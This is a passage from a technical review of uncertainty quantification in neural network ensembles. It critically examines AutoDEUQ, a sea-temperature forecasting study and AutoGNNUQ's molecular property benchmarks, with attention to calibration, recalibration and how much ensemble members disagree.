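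Adding the two terms can also count part of the error twice. The members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance between their predictions. If each member's stated variance matches its own squared error, the average stated variance already includes the disagreement between members, and adding the variance between their predictions counts it again. For example, if the members' average squared error is 9 and the variance between them is 2, the ensemble's squared error is 7 but its stated variance is 11. An ensemble of well-calibrated networks has error bars that are too wide, and more diversity makes this worse. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles narrows once the members are calibrated. One reason may be that the extra width helps when members are overconfident.

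### AutoDEUQ

Neural Ensemble Search varied the architecture of ensemble members, and the hyper-deep ensembles of Wenzel and colleagues varied their training settings. Egele, Lusch and colleagues (2021), in *AutoDEUQ*, searched over both together. Their networks have up to five fully connected layers with optional skip connections. Each layer has 177 options, made up of 16 widths combined with 11 activation functions, plus the option of no layer. The training settings include the learning rate, the batch size and a choice of seven optimisers. The method works as follows:

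1. Train a first batch of networks with random architectures and settings.
2. For each new network, choose an architecture by regularized evolution.
3. Choose the new network's training settings by Bayesian optimisation, ignoring the architecture.
4. Train the network with the Gaussian NLL and add it to a catalogue. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the catalogue contains 500 networks.
5. Build an ensemble of five greedily, as in Neural Ensemble Search, to minimise NLL on validation data.

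The search ranks each network by its own validation NLL, so it rewards accurate predictions and sensible estimates of noise. Disagreement between networks counts only in step 5. The reactor study's search instead ranked networks by root mean squared error (RMSE), which does not depend on their estimated noise variances.

### Smaller errors or better error bars

Egele and colleagues tested AutoDEUQ on ten standard datasets of 308 to 515,345 examples each. It had the lowest NLL on eight of them, while hyper-deep ensembles had the lowest on Boston house prices and Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest on wine quality.

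NLL falls when a network's errors shrink, even if its error bars become no more informative. If every error and every stated standard deviation shrank by the same factor, NLL would fall by the logarithm of that factor. The last column below uses this rule to estimate how much of AutoDEUQ's gain over an ordinary deep ensemble could come from accuracy alone:

| Dataset | RMSE, deep ensemble | RMSE, AutoDEUQ | Fall in NLL | Fall expected from RMSE |
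|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.28 | 3.09 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Concrete | 6.03 | 4.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Energy | 2.09 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| Kin8nm | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Power plant | 4.11 | 3.43 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Protein | 4.71 | 3.52 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Yacht | 1.58 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Year prediction | 8.89 | 7.91 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The tenth dataset, on naval propulsion, is missing because its published RMSE rounds to zero. On six of the nine datasets, NLL improved by less than expected from the smaller errors alone. On the other three, it improved by at most 0.07 more than expected. AutoDEUQ clearly predicts better, but these figures are little evidence that its error bars match its errors better.

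The comparison with the baselines is also weak evidence. Egele and colleagues copied most of the baseline figures from earlier papers, which used their own networks. They ran only the hyper-deep ensembles themselves, and those did very badly, with an NLL of 21.12 on the protein data against 2.48 for AutoDEUQ. They attribute this to the simple network that the method used. A deep ensemble built from the best network in AutoDEUQ's own catalogue would have been a much stronger baseline, but the benchmarks don't include one.

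### A test on a sine curve

Egele and colleagues tried to separate the effects of architecture, training settings and random starts, but only on a toy problem. The data follow $y=2\sin x$, with 200 points between −30 and −20 and 200 noisier points between 20 and 30. A good ensemble should learn both noise levels and become less certain in the gap between the two ranges.

They built four catalogues of 500 networks and chose five from each in the same greedy way. The full method, which varied both architecture and training settings, recovered both noise levels, and disagreement among its networks peaked near the middle of the gap. Varying only the architecture or only the training settings still gave good noise estimates, but disagreement in the gap reflected model uncertainty poorly. The fourth catalogue, 500 random starts of one hand-tuned network, did not capture model uncertainty well either.

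This supports varying both at once, but Egele and colleagues judged the results by looking at plots. The true curve in the gap is known, so they could have counted how often it fell inside the error bars. DeepHyper's software tutorial *From Neural Architecture Search to Automated Deep Ensemble with Uncertainty Quantification* includes code for the same data, so the check would take little work.

They also attribute the differences between four search methods to diversity, which they measure with a score based on distances between architectures. The score divides those distances by their overall size, so doubling every distance would leave it unchanged, and it can't show whether one ensemble is more spread out than another.

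### Forecasting sea temperature

In *Quantifying uncertainty for deep learning based forecasting and flow-reconstruction*, Maulik, Egele and colleagues (2023) applied AutoDEUQ to weekly maps of sea-surface temperature. They compressed each map into a few coefficients, one for each of the main spatial patterns in the data. They then searched for LSTMs that predict the next eight weeks of coefficients from recent ones, training 812 networks in eight GPU-hours. They kept the ten networks with the best validation likelihood instead of selecting greedily, so no step rewarded disagreement among the networks.

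In the eastern Pacific, the ensemble's RMSE grew from 0.33 °C one week ahead to 0.39 °C eight weeks ahead. A single network from the group's earlier search had an RMSE between 0.62 and 0.69 °C. A physics-based ocean model had an RMSE of about 1 °C, though converting between grids may have added to its error. The ensemble also came from a new search, so its improvement over the earlier network can't be attributed to ensembling alone. In a second task, reconstructing a whole map from a few sensors, the ensemble's error was about the same as that of an earlier single network.

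There is little evidence about the error bars themselves. Maulik and colleagues show that disagreement in the reconstruction task was highest along northern coasts, while estimated noise followed El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. They say that uncertainty and error clearly correlate, but don't quantify the correlation or report how often the true temperature fell within the error bars.

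Their forecast maps are also hard to read as error bars. They describe projecting the coefficients' standard deviations back onto the globe and taking the absolute value. Where two patterns have opposite signs, their contributions would partly cancel, whereas independent uncertainties should add up.

### Measuring calibration without classes

A regression network is well calibrated if its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. With Gaussian errors, about 68% of true values should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. The share of true values that actually fall within an interval is called its coverage. Plotting coverage against the expected share, from 0% to 100%, gives a calibration curve, which is the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated network. The miscalibration area is the area between the curve and the diagonal, and it ranges from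 0 at best to 0.5 at worst. Gaussian error bars twice as wide as they should be give an area of about 0.20.

Like ECE, this measure can favour a network that has learned nothing. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) includes a baseline that gives every input the same prediction and the same error bar. On a small part of QM9, the baseline had a miscalibration area of 0.035 and a trained network had 0.284, although the network's RMSE was less than a third of the baseline's.

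The usual remedy for error bars that are too wide or too narrow is to multiply every standard deviation by one number fitted on validation data. This method resembles temperature scaling.

### AutoGNNUQ and molecules

*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) explains that chemists need to know which predictions to trust because laboratory tests are expensive. Many chemists use graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links between them. The network repeatedly updates its description of each atom with information from the atoms bonded to it, then pools these descriptions into one for the whole molecule.

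Jiang and Balaprakash (2020), in *Graph Neural Network Architecture Search for Molecular Property Prediction*, searched for graph networks that predict well. To add error bars, Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2024) adapted AutoDEUQ into AutoGNNUQ in *Uncertainty quantification for molecular property predictions with graph neural architecture search*. AutoGNNUQ searches a space of about 12 trillion architectures with fixed training settings. Regularized evolution trains 1,000 candidates for 30 epochs each. The ten with the lowest validation NLL then train from scratch for 1,000 epochs and form the ensemble. As in the sea-temperature study, the ranking does not account for disagreement between models.

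Jiang and colleagues compared their results with those in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), which tested several uncertainty methods on five datasets. AutoGNNUQ lowered NLL by 93%, to 0.94, on Lipo, a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and by 70% to 92% on three other datasets.

Most of that gain came from badly scaled error bars in the benchmark. When Jiang and colleagues corrected the variances of both methods with two fitted numbers, AutoGNNUQ's lead on Lipo fell from 93% to 28%. These percentages imply that the correction cut the benchmark's NLL from about 13 to 1.3, closing nearly all of the gap. On FreeSolv, the smallest dataset, AutoGNNUQ went from 88% better to 19% worse. The percentages mean little because NLL, as Vieira and colleagues point out, has no natural zero. For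 example, converting energies from kilocalories to kilojoules adds 1.43 to every NLL, which changes every percentage.

### What recalibration does to the advantage

Jiang and colleagues ran two useful controls. One was an ensemble of ten random architectures from the same search space, and the other was Monte Carlo dropout on the best architecture from the search. The table gives the miscalibration area before and after multiplying the error bars by one fitted number:

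| Dataset | Searched ensemble | Random architectures | Dropout, best architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipo | 0.052 → 0.011 | 0.063 → 0.009 | 0.020 → 0.014 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 0.051 → 0.024 | 0.136 → 0.022 | 0.017 → 0.020 |
| FreeSolv | 0.151 → 0.036 | 0.187 → 0.035 | 0.091 → 0.035 |
| QM7 (energies) | 0.268 → 0.029 | 0.243 → 0.020 | 0.217 → 0.028 |
| QM9, internal energy at 0 K | 0.419 → 0.014 | 0.348 → 0.043 | 0.302 → 0.011 |

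Before recalibration, a single searched network with dropout was better calibrated than the searched ensemble on all five. After recalibration, the random ensemble was as good as the searched one or slightly better on the first four. Searched architectures kept an advantage over random ones on most QM9 properties.

The searched ensemble needed recalibration because its error bars were too wide, by a factor of about 1.2 on Lipo, 3.6 on QM7 and 8 on the QM9 energy. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to averaging the members' variances. That probably can't explain the full factor of 8, because ten well-calibrated members with independent errors would make the error bars only about 4.5 times too wide. The members' own variances were probably too large as well.

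On QM7, coverage and NLL imply different widths for the error bars. About 91% of errors lay within one standard deviation, which suggests that the error bars were far too wide. But 3.6% lay beyond two standard deviations, close to the 5% expected, and large errors dominate NLL, so correcting the variances to minimise NLL only reduced it from 5.62 to 5.61. Narrowing the error bars would suit someone who wants typical intervals to be right, but perhaps not someone worried about rare large errors.

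Recalibration is common in this field even without an architecture search. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* describes two studies in which recalibration made error bars more reliable. *Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction* goes further and retunes some layers of a trained deep ensemble, because the ensemble had estimated noise poorly.

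The search improved accuracy on the four smaller datasets, where the searched ensemble had smaller errors than the random one, such as 0.64 against 0.75 on Lipo. The best single architecture with dropout achieved at least two thirds of this improvement on each dataset, with an error of 0.67 on Lipo. So finding one good architecture seems to have mattered more than combining ten different ones.

Jiang and colleagues' most striking accuracy figures appear to be labeled with the wrong units. They report errors of about 0.015 kcal/mol for four QM9 energies, compared with about 2 kcal/mol for an earlier benchmark. But the energies in their plots run from about −600 to −200, which fits QM9's total energies in hartrees. If the errors are also in hartrees, they are about 9 kcal/mol (one hartree is 627.5 kcal/mol), which is worse than the benchmark.

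Results are mixed on how well uncertainty estimates rank errors. The random ensemble had the highest rank correlation between uncertainty and error. AutoGNNUQ did best on nearly all datasets by a measure that compares a method's ordering of predictions with a perfect one, but this measure is in units of error and so favours accurate models. In a separate comparison, an evidential network, a single network that outputs a distribution over possible means and variances, did better than AutoGNNUQ on ESOL and FreeSolv. On the ESOL predictions that each method was most confident about, the evidential network had an RMSE of 0.22, against 0.53 for AutoGNNUQ.

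### Unfamiliar molecules

Jiang and colleagues also tested QM9-trained networks on PC9, which includes kinds of molecule missing from QM9. The ensemble had 80 networks, ten from each of eight searches on different splits of the data. Disagreement among the networks became the larger part of the uncertainty, as it should on unfamiliar data. The miscalibration areas were small, at 0.010 and 0.061 for two electron energies. However, only 85% and 87% of errors lay within two standard deviations, so large errors were more common than expected from the error bars.

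The ensemble was much worse at recognising which molecules were unfamiliar. Unlike QM9, PC9 contains radicals, which are molecules with an unpaired electron. For one of the energies, the average error was 0.30 eV on ordinary molecules and 0.89 eV on radicals. The average disagreement rose only from 0.28 eV on ordinary molecules to 0.31 eV on radicals and the other unusual molecules together. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement captures unfamiliarity, but an increase of about 10% is a weak signal when the error on radicals is about three times as large.

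### Whether graph networks disagree enough

Disagreement may be a poor guide here because ensemble members can make nearly identical predictions. Vieira and colleagues found this when they trained ensembles of five copies of one graph network on eight datasets. On a benchmark of traffic speeds, the ensemble's NLL was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of the baseline that makes the same prediction for every input.

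A simple test kept an ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of three regression datasets, including a subset of QM9, this preserved nearly all of the ensemble's gain in NLL over a single network. The gain therefore came from better predictions, and disagreement between members added almost nothing.

For tasks that predict a value at each node of a graph, they also prove a limit on how much the ensemble's members can disagree. Passing information between neighbouring nodes tends to make the predictions at those nodes similar. If all members fit the same training nodes and their predictions vary smoothly between them, the members cannot differ much elsewhere.

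Vieira and colleagues didn't vary the architecture, so their result doesn't show whether a search would help. AutoGNNUQ does vary it, but disagreement between ensemble members was still smaller than the estimated noise on every dataset except PC9. Jiang and colleagues didn't include an ensemble of copies of their best architecture, so nobody knows whether varying the architecture increased disagreement. Training those copies and repeating the variance swap on both ensembles would show whether varying the architecture improves the error bars.
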